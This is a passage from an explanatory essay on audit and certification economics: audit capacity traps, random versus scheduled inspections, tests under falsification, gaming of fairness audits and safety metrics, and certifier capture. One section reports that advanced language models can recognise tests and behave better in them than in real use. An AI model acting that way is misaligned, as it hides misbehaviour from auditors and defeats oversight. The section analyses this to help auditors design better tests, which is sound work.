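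The trap depends on the assumption that a functioning inspector audits more often than a constrained one even when making little effort. Otherwise, a missed audit might not suggest a lack of capacity. How fast the firm loses confidence also depends on the effort it expects. Each missed audit makes the odds that the inspector is constrained 4.9 times as high if the firm expects maximum effort, but 1.225 times as high if it expects low effort. In the low-effort case, a functioning inspector could still restore deterrence after one missed audit by trying harder.

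### Patient firms and very long silences

Detection also ends a firm's chances of later gains, so a firm with a future may comply even when the expected audit rate is below 0.222. Lukyanov proves that a long enough run of missed audits leads to the trap in every equilibrium, provided the firm is not already too likely to be the committed type, which is always honest. The table gives the results for equal starting odds on the inspector's type and a 5% chance that the firm is committed.

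| Weight on next period (δ) | Expected audit rate below which violation is certain | Missed audits that guarantee the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 18.9% | 61 |
| 0.90 | 9.2% | 575 |
| 0.95 | 6.2% | 1,396 |
| 0.99 | 3.0% | 9,892 |

If a period is a month, a δ of 0.99 corresponds to a discount rate of about 13% a year, which is reasonable for a business. The guarantee would then require 824 years without an audit.

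Each of these figures is a number of missed audits that is certain to start the trap. The trap may begin much sooner, so the figures don't predict when firms start to violate. They are so large partly because of the method of proof. To be sure what the inspector will do, Lukyanov requires the firm to be so pessimistic that it would keep violating even after a run of clean audits (three when δ is 0.5, and 543 when δ is 0.99). A simpler argument, which works only for impatient players, needs only seven missed audits when δ is 0.5.

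The figures also do not show how likely the trap is. For a δ of 0.9, Lukyanov guarantees only that a long enough run of silence has a probability of at least 4.5 in a million. The true probability of entering the trap could be far higher, because the trap can begin earlier. An audit can also interrupt the run. The model convincingly explains why silence erodes deterrence, but it does not show how quickly this happens when firms are patient.

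Other models lead to a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. In *Fraud Power Laws* (2024), as Lukyanov summarises it, Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou model a monitor that seems less effective each time fraud goes undetected, and the fraud grows. More intensive detection can even make a bad monitor lose respect faster, presumably because a miss is stronger evidence against the monitor when a good one would almost certainly have found something. In an earlier version of the paper, the monitor can invest in its own capacity, but a long period without detection eventually makes further investment unattractive.

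Lukyanov's inspector, by contrast, keeps trying because a missed audit leaves the firm's reputation unchanged. Low audit numbers may therefore come from an agency that has given up or from one that is working as hard as it can, and only the first needs better incentives.

### A register of audits or a list of penalties

In Lukyanov's model, missed audits and clean audits have opposite effects on the firm's beliefs, but a list of penalties does not distinguish between them. Starting again from equal odds and maximum effort, a missed audit lowers the expected audit rate from 41% to 15%. A clean audit raises it from 41% to 78%, because the probability that the inspector is constrained falls to 0.02 / 0.82, or 2.4%.

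Suppose a competitor faces the same inspector. If it can read a register of all audits, including clean ones, it knows whether the other firm was audited. If it can read only a list of penalties, and believes the other firm was complying, it learns nothing from an empty list and its estimate stays at 41%.

The extra information can strengthen or weaken deterrence. A competitor that looks one period ahead and expects an audit rate of 41% complies if it knows nothing more. With a register, it would violate after a missed audit, which happens 59% of the time. But if it began by thinking the inspector 80% likely to be constrained, it would expect an audit rate of 17.6% and violate without a register. News of one clean audit would raise the expected rate to 73% and make the competitor comply. In the short run, then, publishing audits can weaken deterrence when firms already fear the inspector,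 but can only strengthen it when they expect few audits.

Dilmé and Garrett find that disclosure has another drawback because the inspector reacts to it. If every inspection is public, firms become more careful as soon as the inspector starts inspecting, so it loses the element of surprise. Violations must then be very common before starting is worth the cost. With the numbers used earlier, firms violate 40% of the time after a period without an inspection and 10% after a period with one. When only convictions are public, the rate never exceeds 18%. Dilmé and Garrett prove that publishing inspections increases violations in the long run if the inspector meets firms often enough. Otherwise, it can increase or reduce them.

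A register is still valuable for judging whether enforcement works, because someone who knows only that a firm has never been penalised can't tell whether it is honest or is dishonest with a constrained inspector. Honest firms become more common among those that survive, because no audit ever removes them, but dishonest firms with constrained inspectors can become more or less common. In Lukyanov's example, 98% of inspectors are constrained. If 1% of firms are committed to honesty, pairs of a dishonest firm and a constrained inspector rise from 97.0% of all relationships at first to 98.1% of those that survive one period. If 20% of firms are committed, the share falls from 78.4% to 77.6%. Someone with only a record of penalties could not tell which was happening.

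Clean audits can also end a capacity trap, because they are evidence that the inspector functions. But the recovery may not last. Another run of missed audits can reduce confidence in the inspector again, and a clean audit makes the firm look more honest, which gives the inspector less reason to audit it.

### A higher floor or a higher peak?

If an absence of audits does damage by suggesting that the inspector is constrained, one remedy is to have constrained inspectors audit more often. Lukyanov compares two systems in which three quarters of inspectors are constrained. In the first, constrained inspectors audit 10% of the time and functioning ones 70%. In the second, the rates are 20% and 40%. The average is 25% in both, so a firm with no other information expects the same audit rate from either.

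After one missed audit, the expected rate drops to 16% in the high-peak system, but only to 24% in the high-floor system. In general, a missed audit lowers the expected rate by *v* / (1 − *p*), where *v* is the variance of audit rates across inspectors and *p* is their average. When inspectors differ less, a firm learns less from a missed audit about which kind of inspector it faces. In Lukyanov's example, very impatient firms are certain to violate when the expected rate is below 21.7%, which takes one missed audit in the high-peak system and five in the high-floor system.

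The disadvantage is that an audit also reassures less, raising the expected rate to 52% in the high-peak system but only 28% in the other. Lukyanov nevertheless shows that a higher floor reduces total harm over a fixed number of periods if firms are in the trap throughout and undetected violations do enough harm relative to the cost of audits. A constrained inspector lets harm continue for longer because it takes longer to catch the violator and end the relationship. The gain may be small. In a numerical example with different audit rates, expected losses over two periods fall from 12.965 to 12.944, less than 0.2%.

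The comparison also assumes that raising the floor costs no more than lowering the peak saves, which is not always true. Lukyanov suggests shared administrative support as one way to help constrained inspectors complete more audits. Buying better detection tools may not increase the number of completed audits. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, find that investing only partly in AI monitoring can give a regulator congestion instead of deterrence. The problem is worst when people have to review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. False alarms then matter as much as the number of violations detected.

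## Should firms know when and how they will be tested?

In the previous models, firms guessed their chance of an audit from what had happened to them and their competitors. An inspector could instead announce the date of the next audit, or publish the test. A restaurant that knows the date can wait until the night before to clean its kitchen, but it may not clean at all if it knows neither the date nor the rules.

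### Fixed dates or random visits

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2018) studies an inspector who cannot fine anyone and relies on publicity. A firm sells a product of high or low quality. Customers cannot tell which, so they pay according to the firm's reputation, defined as the probability they currently assign to high quality. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely, but quality can change at any time. Each inspection reveals the current quality, and the inspector publishes the result.

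Inspections therefore do two jobs. They motivate the firm, which wants to have high quality when the inspector arrives, and they inform customers.

A firm benefits from effort today only at the next inspection, and only if the effect on quality lasts until then. Let *h* be the rate at which this benefit fades, which is the interest rate plus the rate at which quality changes. If the next inspection is a time *T* away, the benefit is multiplied by e^(−*hT*). The firm works hard only if the average of this factor over the possible waiting times is at least a threshold *q*, which is higher when effort costs more.

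Suppose *h* is 1 per year and *q* is 0.5. With fixed dates, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. For e^(−*T*) to be 0.5 then, *T* has to be 0.69 years, so the inspector must come every 8.3 months, or 1.44 times a year. With random visits at an average rate of *m* per year, the average factor is *m* / (*m* + *h*), which reaches 0.5 when *m* is 1, so an average of one visit a year is enough. Random inspection needs fewer visits because the firm's incentive stays constant, whereas a fixed date gives the firm more incentive than necessary as the date approaches.

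Random visits sometimes come so soon after the last inspection that customers already know the firm's quality and learn almost nothing new. This is a drawback for an inspector who values the information itself, such as a school regulator who wants parents to choose well.

Varas and colleagues prove that when both jobs matter, the best policy is to leave a firm alone for a set quiet period after each inspection. When the period ends, the inspector visits some firms immediately and moves the others to a pool, from which it picks firms at random at a constant rate. In the example, with a quiet period of three months, the inspector would have to visit 28% of firms as soon as it ended. The other 72% would enter the pool and wait another year on average. Lengthening the quiet period to 8.3 months raises the share visited immediately to 100%, which is the fixed schedule, and shortening it to zero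 makes all visits random.

Random visits are best when the inspector cares only about motivating firms. Fixed dates tend to be best when firms need little motivation and the information from inspections is valuable. They can also suit an inspector who discounts the future much more heavily than firms do.

All of this assumes that the effects of effort last for a while. If those effects faded ten times as fast and *q* stayed the same, the inspector would need ten random visits a year or a fixed visit every 25 days. A good result would soon be out of date, so it would earn the firm little. An AI product that its developer changes every month may be closer to this case than a school is.

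The firm may also choose the date itself, as when a software company applies for a certificate. Varas and colleagues point to a companion paper, Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas (2018), on the case where the firm triggers a costly disclosure and nobody has committed to a schedule. A firm with this choice will tend to apply when it expects to pass, so customers may learn as much when it lets a certificate lapse as when it renews one.

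### Announcing where audits will fall

An inspector with few staff may deter more violations by announcing where it will inspect. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares police who hide on a road with police who announce where they are. When police are plentiful, or the fine is high relative to the gain from speeding, Lazear recommends secrecy, because drivers then obey the law everywhere. When police are few and the fine is relatively low, secrecy may deter nobody, while an announcement at least makes drivers slow down where the police are.

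The inspector in the earlier example has enough staff to audit only 150 of 1,000 firms, or 15%. With a penalty of 4, that rate is below the deterrence threshold of 22.2%, so all 1,000 firms violate if the inspector keeps its targets secret. If it names the 150 firms in advance, those 150 comply. With a penalty of 8, the 15% rate is above the threshold, so all 1,000 comply if the targets are secret, whereas naming them would lead the other 850 to violate.

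The inspector can do better than either by publishing only part of its plan. It could name a group of 670 firms and secretly choose 150 of them to audit. Each firm in the group then has a 22.4% chance of being audited, just above the threshold, so all 670 comply. Police crackdowns similarly concentrate officers on one place or period. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, show that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for minimising crime. The inspector does have to carry out the audits it promised, even though it expects to find nothing, and accept that the other 330 firms know they won't be audited.

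Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning hard learn more when the teacher tells them what the exam will cover, because otherwise they may not study at all. Stronger students should get a vaguer description, so that they study everything. By analogy, a small company with no compliance staff may need a precise checklist, while a large developer could respond to a broad description by checking its whole product.

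### Air pollution on a published schedule

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) shows what can happen when everyone knows the monitoring dates. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a network of monitoring sites to decide whether counties meet its limits on airborne particles. Most of the monitors use filters that staff must collect and take to a laboratory. Measuring every sixth day costs about half as much as measuring daily, so the EPA lets many sites do that. It publishes the year's dates in advance.

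Zou used satellite images taken every morning to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when the monitors ran. It averaged 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

Several checks suggest that monitoring caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. After 490 of the six-day sites in the EPA's network were retired, the gap around them closed, as pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and barely changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days instead of moving emissions to other days, so the schedule produced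 slightly cleaner air one day in six.

The gap was over 7% when the previous month's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no gap when the air had recently been well within it. Factories rarely see last month's readings, but local governments do, and they face penalties if their county fails to meet the limit. Zou found that local governments were 10% more likely to begin a public air-quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day. The increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, however, and Zou does not identify which polluters cut back.

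More frequent measurement seems to partly substitute for secrecy. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou still found a response at those far from any daily monitor.

Keeping the dates secret would not have solved the whole problem, because local governments also operate monitors and could switch them off without knowing the schedule. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors tended to shut down when local governments had forecast bad air. They examined more than 1,300 monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors.

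### A test that firms are expected to falsify

Publishing the details of a test helps honest firms fix problems but also helps dishonest firms fake results. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) look for the best test when firms know exactly how it works and can falsify its inputs. One of their examples is car emissions, where software made vehicles run cleaner during testing than on the road.

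Each product in the model has a true score, and the inspector wants to approve those that score 0 or more. Approval is worth 1 to the firm. The firm can make its product look better than it is, but the more it exaggerates, the more this costs. In one of the paper's cases, true scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and exaggerating by *x* points costs 2*x* / (1 + *x*).

Suppose the inspector sets the pass mark at 0. Exaggerating by less than one point costs a firm less than approval is worth, so every product between −1 and 0 passes too. A third of the products that pass are then below standard.

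Now suppose the inspector raises the pass mark to 1:

| True score | Exaggeration needed | Cost | Does the firm exaggerate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.20 | No, the cost exceeds 1 | Fails |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Yes | Passes |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | No need | Passes |

Every product that meets the true standard now passes, and no other product does. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this *productive falsification*, because acceptable firms help the inspector by exaggerating. They prove that the best test always relies on it.

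This result is awkward for a regulator because a firm that refuses to exaggerate fails even with an acceptable product. Perez-Richet and Skreta also describe a graded version of the test, in which such a firm with a true score of 0.5 would pass one time in three. Both versions work well when every firm is strategic, but they penalise firms committed to honesty, which customers most want to find.

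Cheaper falsification makes the test worse. If the cost falls from 2*x* / (1 + *x*) to 1.3*x* / (1 + *x*), even the highest possible pass mark cannot fully separate the products. The best test then approves a product just below the standard about 13% of the time, because a firm that already has some chance of approval gains less by paying to fake a better score. If the cost falls further, to *x* / (1 + *x*), acceptable products pass only 80% of the time, and if falsification costs nothing, the test is useless.

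An inspector can therefore safely publish a test if faking the result is expensive. Making it more expensive, for instance by fining manipulation, can help more than hiding the questions. Tools that detect falsification also help, and Perez-Richet and Skreta find that they help most when falsification is cheap.

### Passing a fairness audit with an unfair model

Faking compliance appears to be easy in some AI audits. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies an auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers, which is known as *black-box access*. The auditor checks whether the model favours one of two groups by measuring the difference between their rates of favourable decisions. After the audit, the platform may replace the model, as long as the new one gives the same answers to the auditor's questions, in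 case the auditor asks them again.

Some models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, so the auditor can't infer the remaining answers from those it has seen. The difference between the groups can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Godinot and colleagues prove that if the auditor has tested 10% of each group, the replacement model could still produce differences across a range of 1.8. They also prove that no method of choosing questions does better than picking the same number from each group at random.

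Such flexibility might make the model less accurate. Godinot and colleagues tested four types of model on three datasets, about students' exam results, criminal reoffending and income. They compared the most accurate version of each model with the version that was easiest to manipulate. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the loss in accuracy was below 1%.

They conclude that regulators either need more than black-box access or should require platforms to supply proofs about their models that an auditor can check. An auditor who could inspect the model itself would not have to infer everything from a sample of its answers.

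This does not prove that fairness audits are hopeless. On the two larger datasets, the versions tuned for accuracy were easy to audit, so a platform has to make its model evasive deliberately. The platform also has to know which answers to preserve, and it cannot be sure of this if the auditor's questions look like ordinary traffic. The experiments used fairly small models for tabular data, so they provide little direct evidence about large language models.

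### Gaming a published safety metric

A platform may be able to pass an audit without replacing its model by changing what the audit measures. In *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) consider a regulator that scores each recommended item with an automatic detector and requires the average score to stay below a limit. The same harmful video might score 0.95 with one thumbnail or caption and 0.15 with another.

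In Burnat and Davidson's main example, the audit's limit is a score of 0.20. A platform that wants to maximise engagement recommends only harmful content, always in a version that scores 0.15, and passes the audit. Burnat and Davidson propose grouping the versions of the same content and giving each version the highest score in its group. The platform then gains nothing by changing the thumbnail, and harmful content falls from 100% of recommendations to 7.4%.

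They prove that this is the mildest remedy that removes the advantage of switching versions without lowering any item's score. They also prove that if the highest score in every harmful group is at least 0.85, harmful content can make up at most 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5%, of recommendations. This limit holds whatever the platform wants and even though it knows the whole method, so here the regulator can publish the test.

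The guarantee depends on grouping and labelling the content correctly. High average accuracy is not enough, because a platform could direct all its traffic to a single mislabelled item. If the detector gives every version of some harmful item a score of 0.05 or less, the upper limit rises to 400%, which is too high to constrain anything. The proof also doesn't cover new versions made through changes outside the published list. Burnat and Davidson ran the method on 500 randomly generated catalogues, where harmful content averaged 100% under the ordinary metric and 11.6% under the new one. The scores in all their examples are invented, and they have not tested the method on a real platform.

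### Gaming continuous monitoring

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026), by the same researchers, simulates a firm that reports a compliance figure in 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the Digital Services Act. The auditor checks four of the rounds. If the firm knows which four, it reports honestly in those and overstates the figure by five percentage points in the other eight, and the auditor never notices.

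Burnat and Davidson then kept the same number of random audits but hid the dates. A firm that overstated its figure in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that guessed the dates and behaved honestly on them was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds on average.

Even when audit dates are hidden, a firm can hide an overstated figure by basing it on fewer cases, because the auditor allows for more random error in a smaller sample. A discrepancy counts as suspicious above about 3 points with 1,000 cases, but only above almost 10 points with 100 cases, so an overstatement of 5 points in the smaller sample goes unnoticed even if the auditor checks every round. By requiring a minimum sample size, the auditor can catch this at the first audit, but will also flag firms that really have few cases.

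This paper's only proof is a short one showing that a firm can exploit unaudited rounds if the auditor skips any, and small samples if the auditor checks every round. The other results come from simulations in which firms follow fixed scripts and have nothing to gain or lose, so they show which tricks would work but not which ones a real platform would try. Being caught also changes nothing in the simulations. The firm that overstated in every round misreported as much in unaudited rounds when audit dates were hidden as the schedule-aware firm did when they were public.

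### When the model can tell that it is a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested even when the firm that made it does not know about the test. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that advanced language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when the situation looks like a test. The effect varies between models and kinds of test.

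Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations an auditor cares about. If it recognises four out of five tests as tests and behaves well in those, the auditor will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. The detection probability *d* is then a fifth of what the auditor thinks it is.

The car manufacturers' software also recognized tests, but people at those companies put it there, and a large enough penalty might have stopped them. A language model can learn during training to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. Penalties then work only indirectly, by giving the developer a reason to look for the problem. Hiding the test date from the developer does not help, because the model responds to the content of the test. Auditors need tests that closely resemble real use, or samples of real use.

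### Which details can be public?

The case for secrecy is strongest for details that let a firm behave well only where someone is looking.

| Detail | Publish before the audit? | When the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The standard | Yes. Firms cannot follow a rule they do not know. | If the standard is a score that firms can raise cheaply without improving, the inspector should fix the measure first. |
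| The penalty | Yes. Knowing it does not help a firm escape it. | It deters little if firms think audits are rare. |
| The overall audit rate | Yes, if it is above the deterrence threshold. | If the inspector cannot reach the threshold everywhere, it can announce a smaller group. |
| The date | No, if the firm can improve for a day and then revert. | A fixed date is fine if improvements last, or if the main aim is to inform customers. |
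| The sampled items | No, if the firm can treat them differently from the rest. | Publication is safe if the audit covers everything or if faking costs more than passing is worth. |

An inspector can publish the odds of an audit while keeping secret which firms it has selected. Honest firms still need to know what kinds of questions to expect, so the inspector can give them practice examples that it will not use again.

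Outsiders cannot judge a secret test, and an inspector who keeps the audit dates secret could skip audits without anyone noticing. Publishing the dates and questions afterwards reduces both problems, but the inspector then has to write new questions for the next audit, which may be expensive. Checking the dates is easier when there are many firms because, as Varas and colleagues point out, the inspector can commit to visiting a certain fraction of them in each period. Anyone can count those visits afterwards without having known in advance which firms would be visited.

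## Can a certifier's own reputation keep it honest?

The inspectors in the earlier models might skip an audit, but they always reported what they found. A certifier has a reason to misreport, because the firm that wants the certificate usually pays for it. Certifiers reply that lying would ruin them, since no firm will pay for a label that buyers distrust. The strength of this argument depends on how much a certifier can earn from honest certificates, which in turn depends on what buyers learn from them.

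### What a missing certificate tells buyers

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models a market in which each firm sells one product. Scaled to dollars, the product's value to buyers is between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely. The firm knows the value, but buyers learn it only after using the product. Without certificates, buyers pay the average value, $50, for every product.

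Now a certifier offers to measure a product and publish its exact value for $25. Every firm whose product is worth more than $75 gains by accepting, since it keeps more than $50 after the fee. Once these firms certify, the uncertified products are worth at most $75, and buyers will pay only $37.50 for them. Firms with products worth more than $62.50 then gain by certifying too, which lowers the price of uncertified products again. The process stops when every product worth more than $50 is certified and the rest sell for $25. With a fee of $1, it would continue until only products worth less than $2 were uncertified.

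In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that when sellers can prove their quality at no cost, all but the very worst will do so, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Unravelling requires buyers to be sceptical of uncertified products. If buyers still paid $50 for them, firms whose products are worth between $50 and $75 would not buy a certificate, and the certifier would lose half its customers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this scepticism in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and earned more when the other player guessed high. Players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts. But many guessers overestimated the withheld numbers, and the informed players anticipated this quite accurately. The guessers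 made this mistake when they got no repeated feedback, so it is probably more common among one-time buyers than among professional purchasers.

What buyers can infer from a missing certificate also depends on who pays for certification. Stahl and Strausz (2017) point out that when sellers pay, a missing certificate suggests that the seller has something to hide, whereas when buyers pay, it means only that nobody ordered one. They also find that a certifier paid by buyers has a perverse incentive to obstruct market transparency, so making buyers pay is not a simple cure for conflicts of interest.

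Sceptical buyers also give a monopoly certifier power over firms. In Lizzeri (1999), *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, the certifier chooses its fee and how much of its findings to publish. Suppose it passes every product, publishes only that the product is certified, and charges just under $50. If buyers assume that anything without the certificate is worthless, every firm pays, because certified products sell for the average of $50 and others sell for nothing. The certifier earns almost $50 per firm. If it published exact values, it could earn at most $12.50 per firm on average, by charging $25 to half the firms.

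Buyers learn nothing from such a certificate, even though the certifier hasn't lied. More generally, Lizzeri finds that a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, and that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) adds that a certificate that reveals nothing is safe from corruption, since nobody would pay a bribe for a label that everyone gets. But if firms can choose how much to invest in quality, the certificate has to reveal something to reward them for investing, and that creates a risk of bribery.

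### A bribe against future fees

Economists call it *capture* when a certifier sells favourable results. In Strausz's model, the certifier can offer a firm the top rating for a bribe, without testing the product. Buyers discover the lie when they use the product and never trust that certifier again.

A firm with a product worth less than $50 would normally sell it uncertified for $25. With a false rating of $100 it could sell the product for $100, so it would pay up to $75 for the rating. An honest certifier that charges $25, and whose tests cost nothing, earns $12.50 per period on average. It refuses the bribe if

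*B* ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × π,

where *B* is what the bribe is worth to the certifier, π is its expected profit per period from honest work, and δ is the weight on next period's payoff. The fraction converts a profit in every future period into a single sum today. If δ is 0.9, the fraction is 9 and the future profits are worth $112.50, so the certifier turns down the $75. If δ is 0.8, they are worth only $50 and it takes the bribe. The two sides are equal when δ is 6/7, or 0.857.

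The table shows how this minimum changes.

| Situation | Bribe's worth to the certifier | Honest profit per period | Minimum δ for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee $25, free testing | $75 | $12.50 | 0.857 |
| Fee cut to $10 | $90 | $8.00 | 0.918 |
| Testing costs $20, fee $35 | $65 | $4.50 | 0.935 |
| Two certifiers split the work at $25 | $75 | $6.25 | 0.923 |
| Bribe loses half its value in disguise | $37.50 | $12.50 | 0.750 |
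| Buyers discover only one lie in three | $75 | $12.50 | 0.947 |

Strausz assumes that buyers discover every lie. In the last row they miss some, so a lie puts only a third of the future profits at risk. Many certificates cover properties, such as data security, that buyers can't easily observe even after years of use. For those certificates, the minimum could be much higher.

Strausz's best-known result is that honesty may require a fee above the one that maximises the certifier's profit. A higher fee leads better firms to go without a certificate, which raises the price of uncertified products. A firm that can get more for an uncertified product will pay less for a false rating. In this example, raising the fee from $25 to $29.30 only lowers the minimum δ from 0.857 to 0.854, and setting the fee too low is a bigger danger.

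Competition is therefore risky, because it cuts fees and divides future work among certifiers. Strausz concludes that price competition would leave a single certifier in the market. In Lizzeri's model, by contrast, competition helps because rivals push each other to reveal more. The results differ because Lizzeri's certifiers can withhold information but never lie, while Strausz's can lie but have to report an exact value. A regulator who licenses more certifiers might get more informative reports or less honest ones.

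The same arithmetic suggests why firms use outside certifiers. A firm that sells a product only once every ten periods needs a δ of 0.96 to resist exaggerating its own quality, because its next sale is so far away, whereas a certifier that serves all the firms has business to lose in every period.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. According to Strausz, Enron allegedly bribed Andersen indirectly, with lucrative additional work. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then separated auditing from consulting in the United States. Strausz warns that this could backfire, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose. But the Act also makes it harder to disguise a bribe as a consulting contract, so it reduces both the bribe an auditor could take and the future income it would risk by taking one. The model can't explain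 why Andersen gave in, because it assumes that buyers trust only certifiers for whom honesty pays.

A longer career also doesn't always make an auditor more honest. In *Monitoring with career concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2022), auditors must keep investing in their ability, and unpunished misconduct shows that they are ineffective. The people they oversee therefore misbehave partly to discourage them. Long-serving auditors accept bribes to hide evidence, and term limits reduce the incentive to misbehave.

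### When firms choose who rates them

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. Many mortgage-based securities with the highest rating, AAA, collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The agencies had argued that they would never be deliberately lax because their reputations were at stake. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find that this argument holds only if an agency earns enough of its income from work other than rating complex products. If complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings all the time. It can profit from this because investors who trust it will believe several inflated ratings before they catch on.

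*The Credit Ratings Game*, by Bolton, Shapiro and Freixas, models a market with three problems: agencies want to attract business, some investors take ratings at face value, and borrowers can shop around for ratings and buy only the most favourable one. In this model, agencies inflate ratings more in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer failures expose bad ratings.

*Rating shopping*, the practice of seeking several ratings and using only the best, can mislead buyers even if every rater is honest. Suppose each rater wrongly passes a bad product 10% of the time, independently of the others. A firm that submits a bad product to five raters and publishes only the best result has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting a pass. No rater has lied, so none has damaged its reputation. More competition among raters worsens the problem because firms have more raters to try.

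Bolton and colleagues recommend upfront payment, compulsory publication of every rating, and oversight of rating methods. In 2008 the three largest rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for reviewing mortgage securities even if the issuer then hired someone else. An upfront fee removes the reward for a favourable rating on the current deal, but the issuer still decides whom to approach next time. Compulsory publication addresses ratings shopping more directly, since a buyer who sees one pass and four failures will discount the pass. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model, in which a central platform pays the agency instead of the issuer doing so.

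*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of a similar reform in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to get an annual pollution audit from a private auditor they chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. For about half the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

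Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit on particulate pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut back.

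Some auditors worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed group. Their skills and public reputations were the same in both places, so the difference must come from the rules. Under the old system, plants seem to have hired auditors with a reputation for leniency. In terms of the inequality, an honest auditor had few future fees to protect. But the trial changed several rules at once, so it does not show whether random assignment would work without the repeat measurements.

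Buyers can also fail to punish a careless certifier. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) checked sites with the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor judged 5.4% of the TRUSTe sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites it tested. Having a seal was therefore a bad sign about a site, the opposite of what the unravelling argument predicts. Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe checked little, while dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. Sites with a seal from BBBOnLine, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than average.

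The comparison isn't entirely fair to TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices and never promised an absence of spam. But in 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual reviews it told the public it conducted. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

Edelman had published early results in 2006, yet TRUSTe kept selling seals throughout the period when it was missing reviews. The buyers in Strausz's model would have abandoned it, but real visitors to a website may never learn that the site misused their data, and if they do, they may not remember which seal it displayed. A public authority had to discover the missed reviews, so in this case the certifier itself needed outside inspection.

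### Should the public know how good an auditor is?

Marinovic and Szydlowski (2023) show in *Monitor Reputation and Transparency* that auditors can become less diligent when a regulator inspects them and publishes what it finds. A regulator might do this to help buyers who can't tell good auditors from bad ones.

The auditor in this model is either a committed type that catches every manipulation of a firm's accounts or a strategic type that catches manipulation with probability *e*, which rises with its effort. Effort lowers the auditor's payoff, and nobody else can see it. The auditor's reputation, *R*, is the probability that it is the committed type. Managers choose an amount of manipulation equal to (1 − *R*)(1 − *e*), so they manipulate less when they think detection is more likely. Manipulation that the auditor misses may later cause a public scandal, which proves that the auditor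 is the strategic type and leaves it unable to charge for its work.

Auditors with middling reputations therefore work hardest, because effort is worth most when scandals are a real danger and the auditor has a valuable reputation to lose. An auditor with a poor reputation has little to lose, while one with an excellent reputation discourages so much manipulation that there is little to catch. As a rough illustration, suppose the value of a reputation is proportional to *R* and manipulation equals 1 − *R*. The product *R*(1 − *R*) is 0.09 when *R* is 0.1, 0.25 when *R* is 0.5, and 0.09 again when *R* is 0.9.

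This pattern appears only when the cost of effort is moderate. Marinovic and Szydlowski find that if the cost is very high, the auditor never works, and if it is low, the auditor works even with a poor reputation, though still not with a nearly perfect one.

Suppose that *R* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.3, so that manipulation is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The regulator then discovers the auditor's type and publishes it. Half the time, the auditor is the committed type, and manipulation falls to zero. The other half of the time, the auditor is strategic and stops making an effort because it has no reputation left to protect, so manipulation rises to 1. The average is 0.5, which is worse than the original 0.35. Publishing on a fixed future date doesn't solve the problem, because a strategic auditor knows that its reputation will end on that day however hard it works.

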